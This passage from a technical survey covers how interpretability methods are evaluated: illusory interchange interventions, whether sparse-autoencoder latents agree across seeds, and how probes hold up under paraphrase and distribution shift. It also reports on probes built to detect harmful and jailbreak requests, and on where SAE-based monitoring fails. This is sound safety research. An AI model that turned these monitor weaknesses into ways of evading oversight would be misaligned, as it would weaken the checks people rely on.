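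The standard argument for interchange interventions doesn't rule out this problem, because although the value 6/√2 along the direction occurs on a real input, the complete activation (4, 2, 2) never does. DAS is especially prone to the problem because it searches for any direction that produces the expected output, and a large network has many of them.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found an example in GPT-2, using the sentences about Mary and John. Within one layer, swapping a single direction had a substantial effect, although swapping all of the layer's activations did not. The layer computes 3,072 numbers and passes on only 768, so many directions in it have no effect of their own. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that had no effect of its own, most of the direction's effect on the answer disappeared. A direction elsewhere in the model passed the same test, so they did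 not conclude that all such findings are illusions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion was so broad that it included some intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed check could reject good ones. They attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that the problem is common in practice, but the arithmetic above still shows that a correct answer after a swap is not enough to identify the pathway a model normally uses.

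Two of the usual precautions do not catch this error. One is testing on new inputs, and RAVEL and MIB both hold data back to do this. It exposes directions that fit only the training examples, but the misleading direction in the small network works for every possible x. The other is comparing with a random direction, which the misleading direction would easily beat.

A more useful check is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and repeat the swap, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda did. In the small network, dropping h₁ from the direction leaves only h₂, which is zero for both inputs, so the swap has no effect. Another is to swap the whole activation, as MIB does for comparison. If swapping one direction has a much larger effect than swapping the whole activation, the direction may be using an inactive pathway, although other information in the activation could also be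 cancelling the effect.

Another option is to choose directions without using their effect on the output. In the example, the difference between the two activations is (4, 0, 4), which cannot include h₂ because h₂ never varies. Likewise, the difference between average activations in a large model cannot include a direction along which activations never vary. On AxBench, however, using the difference between averages scored 0.239 for steering, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1, which learns its direction from the output.

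## Robustness to seeds, wording and unfamiliar data

Researchers test robustness by repeating an analysis with another random seed, another wording or text from another source, and checking whether the result changes. For example, an intervention may show that an SAE latent controls a model's answer, but a second SAE trained on the same activations may not contain that latent.

How to interpret a changed result depends on what the researchers varied. An SAE's random seed sets the SAE's initial weights and doesn't affect the network under study, so if two seeds produce different latents, the difference comes from the method. Rewording a text does change the network's activations, so a different result may mean either that the method is fragile or that the network treats the two wordings differently.

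### From robustness to faithfulness

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that robust explanations should tend to be faithful. Several explanations may fit a model's behaviour on one set of inputs, although only some describe what the model is actually doing. Testing them on other inputs should eliminate the ones that fit by coincidence.

Lee and colleagues call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, and illustrate why with a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine form for "the doctor". Suppose one neuron makes it choose the masculine form, and in the available data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron may respond to the profession, which would make the model biased, or to the mention of a man, which would not. Only sentences about female doctors, or about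 men with other jobs, can show which it is, so repeating the experiment on similar data would not help, however often it was done.

So the argument works only if the variation breaks the coincidence, and a new seed usually doesn't. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are a counterexample. They are the same every time they are calculated on the same data, but editing them did worse on RAVEL than changing nothing would have. Similarly, the probe that Devbunova found was detecting a prompt's format instead of its purpose would probably learn the format again from any seed, because the problem was in its training data.

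The argument also fails when the model itself is brittle. Suppose a model classifies "Paris is the capital of France" as true but gets the same statement wrong when it contains two typos. A faithful reading of the model's judgement must change with the typos; otherwise it is tracking something other than that judgement. Researchers therefore need to compare the stability of a reading with the stability of the model's answers.

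### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 7 in one SAE may correspond to latent 5,012 in another. To compare two SAEs, researchers pair every latent in the first with a different latent in the second and choose the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. For two SAEs with m latents each,

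agreement = [cos(d₁, d′₁) + cos(d₂, d′₂) + … + cos(dₘ, d′ₘ)] / m

where dᵢ is a decoder direction in the first SAE and d′ᵢ is the direction paired with it in the second. Suppose two SAEs with three latents each have these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A1 clearly belongs with B2. Pairing A2 with its nearest neighbour, B1, would leave A3 with B3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 2.05. Pairing A2 with B3 and A3 with B1 gives 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.75 = 2.30. The algorithm chooses the second pairing, so the agreement is 2.30/3 = 0.77. A simpler measure, the average of each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour, gives (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.75)/3 = 0.83, which is higher because it uses B1 twice.

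Researchers also report the share of latents that have a close match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately. They count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. If the table shows decoder similarities, A1 and A3 could count as shared, but A2 could not.

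### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds. About 35% of the latents in each SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell only slowly as more SAEs were added to the comparison, and the trend suggested that it would level off above zero. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while adding latents or letting more of them be active at once reduced it.

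Latents that appeared in more SAEs had better readability scores on average, but some that appeared in only one also scored highly. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but the latent it was paired with in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. A search for latents related to deception, for example, could therefore fail just because of the SAE's seed.

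Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, which also averages similarity over matched latents. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations scored 0.80. On artificial data, the metric reliably tracked how well the SAEs recovered the true features. On real activations, greater consistency correlated with more similar descriptions of the latents.

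An average similarity of 0.80 is not directly comparable with a 30% share of shared latents. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80 and at most 50% of the latents would count as shared. If every pair had a similarity of 0.8, the average would be the same but all the latents could count as shared.

The two studies also disagree about which SAEs are more consistent, and the choice of measure does not settle the question. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the latent values, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that different numbers of dead latents, which are never active, may explain part of the discrepancy.

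### Agreement from a shared starting point

*Ablating Archetypes* examines archetypal SAEs, which their inventors reported to be more stable than other SAEs. Each decoder direction in an archetypal SAE is a weighted average of cluster centres computed from the activations, sometimes with a small adjustment. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the runs in the original comparison all started from the same cluster centres, so their decoders were identical before training began. To test whether this was enough to produce agreement, they gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting point. They measured the distance between two runs as 1 minus the agreement defined above.

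| SAE | Distance between runs, image model | Distance between runs, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAEs agreed best when they had a shared start, so the archetypal design was not the source of the stability. In another experiment, both types started from different random decoders. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest neighbour fell to about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs but only to 0.35 for archetypal ones. The study used untuned settings and covered one layer of a small language model and pictures of rabbits, so archetypal SAEs might do better elsewhere.

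Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training, because runs that end close together are evidence that the data determine the result only if they started far apart. The same problem could affect comparisons between published SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers found matching latents in SAEs for neighbouring layers.

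Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement if the mean activation is far from zero. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity between cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Without this correction, a method whose directions are close to the mean activation would appear consistent whatever it had learned.

Some changes to training make independent runs more similar. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1, which removes some of the freedom that lets different seeds reach different solutions. On Gemma-2-2B, this increased agreement between seeds, improved reconstruction and almost eliminated dead latents.

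### Good scores from different latents

SAEs with different latents can do equally well on standard tests, so a good score does not imply that another training run would find the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. The third column shows how often pairing latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner, however weak the similarity.

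| SAE type | Training tokens (millions) | Same partner in both pairings (%) | Shared, with similarity above 0.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| ReLU | 25 | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| ReLU | 50 | 85.3 | 47.3 |
| BatchTopK | 5 | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| BatchTopK | 25 | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| BatchTopK | 50 | 83.5 | 28.9 |

The usual scores barely reflected these differences. One ReLU SAE recovered 99.3% of the loss after 5 million tokens, compared with 99.5% for its reference. Its RAVEL score was slightly higher with less data, at 0.657 against 0.641. Reconstruction was often close to the reference after 25 million tokens, while the share of matching latents was still rising at 50 million.

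Even the figures for matching partners may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of paired latents from ReLU SAEs, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both SAEs, number 2,782 in one example and 1,507 in the other. This would be extremely unlikely with independent random starts, so the SAEs probably began with the same weights. Latent 2,782 responds to the word "average" in one SAE and to mathematical formatting in the other, so two latents can evidently be paired in both the encoder and the decoder without being the same feature.

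SAEs can also score equally well because they describe the same space with different directions. For example, one set of directions could be (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and another could be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The directions within each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets cover the same four-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.5 to any direction in the other, so none would count as shared.

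Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that latents that changed with the seed clustered in small subspaces, and that these subspaces reappeared from seed to seed. These latents also contributed little to reconstruction or prediction. In such cases, researchers can rely on the subspace but have no reason to prefer one seed's directions within it.

### Features that persist across sizes and data

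Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that unstable latents don't rule out a true set of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small SAE finds the most common of these features and larger SAEs keep them while adding rarer ones. The basic result requires that no two features always occur together and that the number of active latents suits the data.

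Their informal example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and has room for only a few words in their vocabulary. Coining "sidewalktree" would save a word. But to describe a tree alone, this person would need another word for "without the sidewalk". The vocabulary would then be as large as before, and the descriptions would be longer. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient, so people with different daily lives would tend to choose them.

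Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the decoder directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Comparing when the latents were active, instead of their directions, gave figures of 59.7% and 66.4%.

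They also trained SAEs on different collections of text, and pairs of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero, so similar data alone did not explain the overlap between the SAEs.

The persistence rate of about 70% is much higher than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B, but the two figures come from different comparisons. Peng and colleagues looked for the latents of a small SAE in larger ones. Paulo and Belrose compared pairs of large SAEs, most of whose latents would not fit in a small one. They also found more overlap between smaller SAEs, and Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist. Both sets of results are consistent with common features being stable and rarer ones unstable.

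Two other differences could also have raised the 70% figure. Peng and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match, and embeddings of whole texts may be easier to break into stable features than activations for single tokens.

Some of the instability across sizes may come from forcing SAEs to be too sparse. For the property "starts with a", the F1 score of the best latent fell as the SAE grew and then rose again at the largest sizes. In the medium-sized SAEs, many of the words activated separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" instead, much as in feature absorption. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones.

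### Changes in wording

To test robustness to wording, researchers can rewrite a text without changing its meaning and compare the two results. For texts x₁ to xₙ and paraphrases x′₁ to x′ₙ, a simple measure of paraphrase consistency is

consistency = [s(x₁, x′₁) + s(x₂, x′₂) + … + s(xₙ, x′ₙ)] / n

where s is the similarity of the two results, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a probe, s can be 1 if the predicted label stays the same and 0 if it changes. For an SAE, s can be the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. If latents 1 to 4 are active on the original and latents 2 to 5 on the paraphrase, s is 3/5 = 0.6.

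A method can be highly consistent without measuring anything. A probe that always answers "true" has a consistency of 1, and latents that are active on almost every text inflate the overlap. Researchers can detect this by calculating the same score for unrelated texts, where it should be much lower. They also need to know how consistent the model itself is, because if its answers change on 20% of the paraphrases, a faithful reading of those answers should change on the same 20%.

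*Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that small changes to the input could substantially alter which concepts an SAE appeared to detect while barely changing the model's output. This is evidence against treating the SAE as a guide to the model's behaviour, and it makes relying on SAE latents alone risky in a monitoring system.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether a model's own representation is fragile. They altered true and false statements from four data sets by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating the statements, rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained probes on ten language models to separate true statements from false ones.

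Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were using perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 3 gives about 20. They trained a new probe on each altered data set, so a lower score could not simply be due to an old probe fitted to the original wording.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on a set of simple, unaltered statements. Their scores fell as perplexity rose, with a standardised slope of −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a multilayer one. Haller and colleagues also asked the model directly whether each statement was true and computed a score from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. This score fell faster, with a slope of −0.64. The model was therefore getting worse at the task along with the probes, as one would expect if the probes were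 faithful and the model was brittle.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, probe scores fell at a similar rate even on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Perplexity did not explain every result. Translation lowered probe scores sharply without making the text measurably less familiar, while negation had almost no effect on the multilayer probe.

Some of the decline may come from the altered statements themselves rather than from what the model knows. A badly misspelled name may no longer identify anyone, and a machine translation may contain mistakes, so even an ideal model would do worse on some of them. The results for larger models are also ambiguous, because the multilayer probe's scores fell most steeply on the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, while the models' direct answers became slightly more robust with size. The probe may have been less robust than the model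 at that scale.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Researchers usually train a probe once, then apply it to new data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested how well this works with more than 2,000 probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They kept the number of training examples fixed and made the training data increasingly different from the test data.

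They scored each probe by discarding the answers it rated least reliable and measuring how much the average quality of the remaining answers improved. A score of 1 means the probe ranked the answers as well as possible, 0 means it did no better than a random ranking, and a negative score means it did worse than random. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions with short answers, averaged over three test sets. The two probes are small multilayer networks of the same design that read different layers. The last column uses only the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no training.

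| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data set as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other data sets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several data sets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One data set, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

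The middle-layer probe beat the answer probability on familiar data, but lost this advantage when its training data came from a different source. On tasks with long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. The answer probability was not useful on these tasks either, with a score of −0.01.

A fixed probe can fail on new data because the information is missing from the new activations or because the network encodes it differently. Suppose activations store correctness along the direction (1, 0) for trivia questions and along (0, 1) for science questions. A probe trained on trivia would do no better than chance on science, even though a new probe trained on science could score perfectly. Stacey and colleagues found evidence of such a change in encoding. Linear probes still performed well when trained and tested on each data set separately, so the information was still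 present.

In Haller and colleagues' study, by contrast, newly trained probes also got worse. The two findings are compatible because Stacey and colleagues switched between ordinary data sets, while Haller and colleagues distorted the statements. Together they show why a drop in a fixed probe's score is hard to interpret without a newly trained probe for comparison.

The choice of which activations a probe uses also mattered more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Averaged over Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the scores on familiar data were 0.58 for a probe that used the average activation over the whole answer and 0.57 for one that used only the last token. When the probes were trained on a different task, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. The grading method affected the results too. On short answers, the middle-layer probe on Llama, after training on several data sets from a different task,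 kept 56% of its original score under the study's usual automatic measure and 71% when a language model graded the answers. A claim that a probe is robust therefore needs to specify both the kind of unfamiliar data and the grading method.

Probes that read SAE latents can also do poorly on new data because the SAE may not preserve the information they need. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) compared these probes with probes on raw activations, using eight unfamiliar data sets, in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*. The SAE probes did worse on both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers suspected that the SAEs had learned shortcuts from words that often occur together, so they trained new SAEs on text after randomly replacing 30% of the tokens with "...".

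At an L0 of 20, this raised the average AUROC on the unfamiliar data by 1.5% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, although probes on raw activations still did better. It also reduced feature absorption on both models. On Pythia-160M, explained variance fell slightly, from 72.2% to 71.3%, so choosing between the two SAEs by reconstruction alone would have favored the less robust one.

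## Adaptability to new tasks, domains and models

A probe or SAE that stops working after a change may still be easy to repair. Researchers can measure its adaptability by how much the repair requires in labelled examples, unlabelled text, computing time or their own work. This depends on what has changed. A new task means predicting a different property from the same activations, which usually requires new labels. In a new domain, the property stays the same but the texts differ, for example financial filings instead of web pages. A new model produces different activations for the same texts, so a meaningful direction from the old model may have no meaning in the new one.

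### Counting the labels a new task needs

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, judge a representation by how much data a probe needs to learn a task from it. They start from the learning curve L(n), the probe's average loss on new examples after training on n labelled ones. Ordinary probe evaluation reports L(n) for whatever n the data set provides. Mutual information corresponds to the loss with unlimited data, and description length adds up the losses from L(1) to L(n).

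Whitney and colleagues instead ask the researcher to choose an acceptable loss, ε, and then measure the cost of reaching it in two ways:

sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

surplus description length = max(0, L(1) − ε) + max(0, L(2) − ε) + …

Sample complexity counts examples. The surplus also reflects how badly the probe does before it reaches the target. Suppose two representations have these learning curves:

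| Training examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Loss with B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A looks better with three examples, but B looks better with five. A's advantage lasts longer when measured by description length, because that total includes B's early mistakes. The two totals are equal at eight examples, at 3.3 each, and B's is lower after that. For a target loss of 0.4, A needs two examples and B needs four, with surpluses of 0.1 and 1.2. For a target of 0.2, B needs five examples and has a surplus of 2.0, while A never reaches the target. So A is better for a rough classifier and B for an accurate one, regardless of how many examples the evaluation used.

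Real curves cross too. Whitney and colleagues trained probes to recognise handwritten digits from three representations.

| Representation | Loss after 60 examples | Loss after 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from a network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Code from an autoencoder trained on digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

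The autoencoder's code ranked first of the three with 60 examples and last with 31,936. With only 60 examples, the measured sample complexity would have been "more than 60" for all three, which correctly indicates that it is too early to choose.

The ELMo layers from the earlier probing studies show the same problem. Layer 0, the word vectors without context, had the shortest description length with 461 labelled examples, but layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838. Layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples to reach a loss of 0.1, half as many as layer 2.

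These measures still depend on the type of probe, how researchers train it, and the choice of ε. For benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as ε. They also accept that L(n) is a reasonable guide when the amount of data is fixed.

### SAE probes on 113 data sets

SAEs should reduce the number of labels a new task needs. If one latent already represents the concept, a probe only has to find that latent, so it has less opportunity to learn noise than a probe trained on thousands of raw activation values. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and published SAEs with up to a million latents.

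Kantamneni and colleagues compared k-sparse SAE probes on 16 or 128 latents with five ordinary methods on raw activations, including logistic regression and a small multilayer network. To imitate a practitioner choosing among tools, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC for each task and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods available and once with SAE probes added. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the practitioner picks the SAE probe and gets a test AUROC 0.02 lower than without it.

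| Condition | What varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in the average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
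| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated, altered or harder test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Adding several SAE probes to the toolbox could have put SAEs at a disadvantage, since each one adds a chance of picking a method that did well in validation only by luck. But SAE probes also lost when the researchers compared the best one directly with the ordinary methods.

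In one failure on shifted data, the best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 after the researchers translated the test texts into French. The score fell because the latent represented an English expression more than the idea of a living room. It was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one. On this task and one other, removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant raised scores by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered them.

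The choice of baseline could have reversed the conclusion. An earlier study at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on some of their tasks, the SAEs' win rate against ordinary probes that read only the last token rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the ordinary probes read the whole text too, by learning which tokens to attend to, and the SAEs' win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a pattern throughout the project, with promising results for SAEs disappearing whenever the researchers worked hard on the baseline.

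Probing performance rose slightly across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that probing is still a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect list of the model's features might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probes.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a task closer to practical safety work. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma 2 to detect requests for harmful help. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. The unfamiliar test set had prompts from different sources, new jailbreaks, and harmless requests about harmful text, such as requests for synonyms of its key words.

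An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse on the unfamiliar set. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few latents should be less able to rely on accidental cues.

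Part of the loss arose because the SAE discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data. Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered its AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data.

Another possible explanation is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. Or the SAE may represent accidental cues as cleanly as real ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not steer it toward the real ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, and say they are no longer confident that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here.

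### Whether usefulness should decide

Smith and colleagues doubt that a model has a single set of true concepts for an SAE to find, so they wanted to test SAEs on tasks that make no reference to interpretability. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find realistic cases where they beat good baselines. Their own result would not have been enough to change their plans, but there were also Kantamneni and colleagues' results, failures in steering, including AxBench, and failures in removing knowledge from models. Smith and colleagues reduced their work on improving SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

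Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends that the whole field measure progress on proxy tasks. It also advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only if those fail.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) accepts that SAEs may do worse in these comparisons but argues that they are still useful for discovering unknown concepts. Probing and steering both begin with a concept that the researcher has already named, whereas in discovery the researcher is looking for one. An auditor may want to know what biases a model's decisions without knowing in advance what to look for, and a medical researcher may want to find out which features of patients' records predict an illness. Researchers can't train an ordinary probe for such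 problems because they don't yet have a concept to label.

The studies with negative results partly support this reply. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts in their data included questions. They fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe, and were not sure they would have found the problem without the latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a data set of human and AI writing, where AI texts tended to end with a full stop and human texts with a space.

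They also found a latent that seemed to mark ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels of CoLA, a standard grammar data set. A majority vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent matched the corrected label more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe did considerably better than logistic regression. Probes trained on wrong labels can learn the mistakes, but the SAE was trained without the labels.

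Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that logistic regression could also expose both flaws. This makes SAEs less distinctive, but they ran this check after they had learned from the SAE what to look for. A fair test of discovery would measure which method finds an unknown problem sooner, and neither study did. SAEs would also need to find the same things more than once, which is uncertain when so many latents change with the random seed.

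Task performance is good evidence about whether to use a method, but weaker evidence about what its latents represent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones in sparse probing, so a good task score would not show that an SAE had found the model's features. An SAE may also score poorly because the model has no compact feature for the task, rather than because the SAE missed the model's features.

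### Features that should carry over to a new domain

A latent for a general concept should work wherever the concept appears. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this with answerability, or whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions, to find the SAE latents in a Gemma 2 chat model that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied the same latents to other kinds of question. In one set, the model had to solve equations, some with an undefined variable. In another, it had to say whether it knew the age of a person, who might or might not be a celebrity.

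On SQuAD itself, the best latents were about 80% accurate and a linear probe about 90%. Neither was reliable on other datasets. Several latents and the probe did well on equations, and a few latents matched the probe on IDK, another set of questions about passages. On the celebrity questions, some latents did well while the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Choosing latents and training probes on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make results on the other datasets much worse.

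Heindrich and colleagues did find better SAE latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities at an earlier layer, but these were not the latents selected using SQuAD. Combining several of the SQuAD-selected latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on other domains. The problem was therefore at least partly the search, which could not distinguish a general answerability latent from one that works only for passages. Finding the better latents required labels from each new domain, and the main reason to want a general feature is to avoid needing those labels.

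### Refitting an SAE without labels

Sometimes the SAE itself no longer fits the activations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, trace part of the problem to geometry. Activations are large along some directions and small along others, and an SAE learns to cover the large ones. On a different kind of text, the large directions change. Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch as

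gap = ‖P_new − P_SAE‖

Here the matrix P_new projects an activation onto the main directions for the new text, the matrix P_SAE projects it onto the main directions of the SAE's decoder, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose the SAE covers only the direction (1, 0), while activations on the new text all point along (0.8, 0.6). An activation of (8, 6) becomes (8, 0), losing 36 of its squared length of 100. The squared gap is 0.72, and half of it equals the share lost, 0.36. The relation is not exact in more dimensions, but Lim and colleagues prove that the squared gap bounds the avoidable part of the loss from above and below.

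Their repair keeps the encoder, so every latent is active on the same texts and to the same degree as before. It first rotates the decoder's directions onto the main directions of the new activations, then adjusts them to reconstruct those activations, using a form of linear regression that penalises moving too far from the rotated version. Both steps have exact formulas, so neither needs gradual training. The table gives results for an SAE on GPT-2 with HaluEval, a set of prompts that tend to make models state falsehoods. "Effect of top latents" is how far the model's output score falls, on a normalised scale, when researchers remove the 32 most important latents.

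| SAE | New data | Time | Effect of top latents (higher is better) | Change in the model's loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | None | 1.134 | 0.0406 |
| Fine-tuned | 5 million tokens | 2 minutes | 1.155 | 0.0218 |
| Retrained from scratch | 100 million tokens | 39 minutes | 1.276 | 0.0300 |
| Refitted decoder | About 2,000 activations | 0.5 seconds | 1.303 | 0.0017 |

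The method also did well on recent web text and financial filings, and on Pythia-1.4B, though retraining sometimes matched or slightly beat it there. The gains were small on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. For an SAE with 128,000 latents, the effect of the top latents rose from 0.789 to 0.794, and the change in loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

Closing the gap does not guarantee a good repair. Lim and colleagues tried each step separately on GPT-2 with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. Rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 but gave the worst result, lowering the effect of the top latents from 0.74 to 0.44. The regression step alone raised the effect to 0.85 and left a gap of 5.88. Both steps together gave the best result, an effect of 0.96 with a gap of 1.59.

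Keeping the encoder makes the repair fast but limits what the repair can fix. The "living room" latent that is inactive on French would stay inactive. The repair can also change a latent's meaning without changing its activity, because the latent's direction determines its effect on the output. For one prompt that GPT-2 should complete with "American", the three most important latents together scored −0.55 before the repair, favouring unrelated words over nationalities, and +1.39 afterward, favouring nationalities. Old descriptions of when a latent is active may still be correct, but researchers would have to check again what it does.

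### Moving an SAE to a chat model

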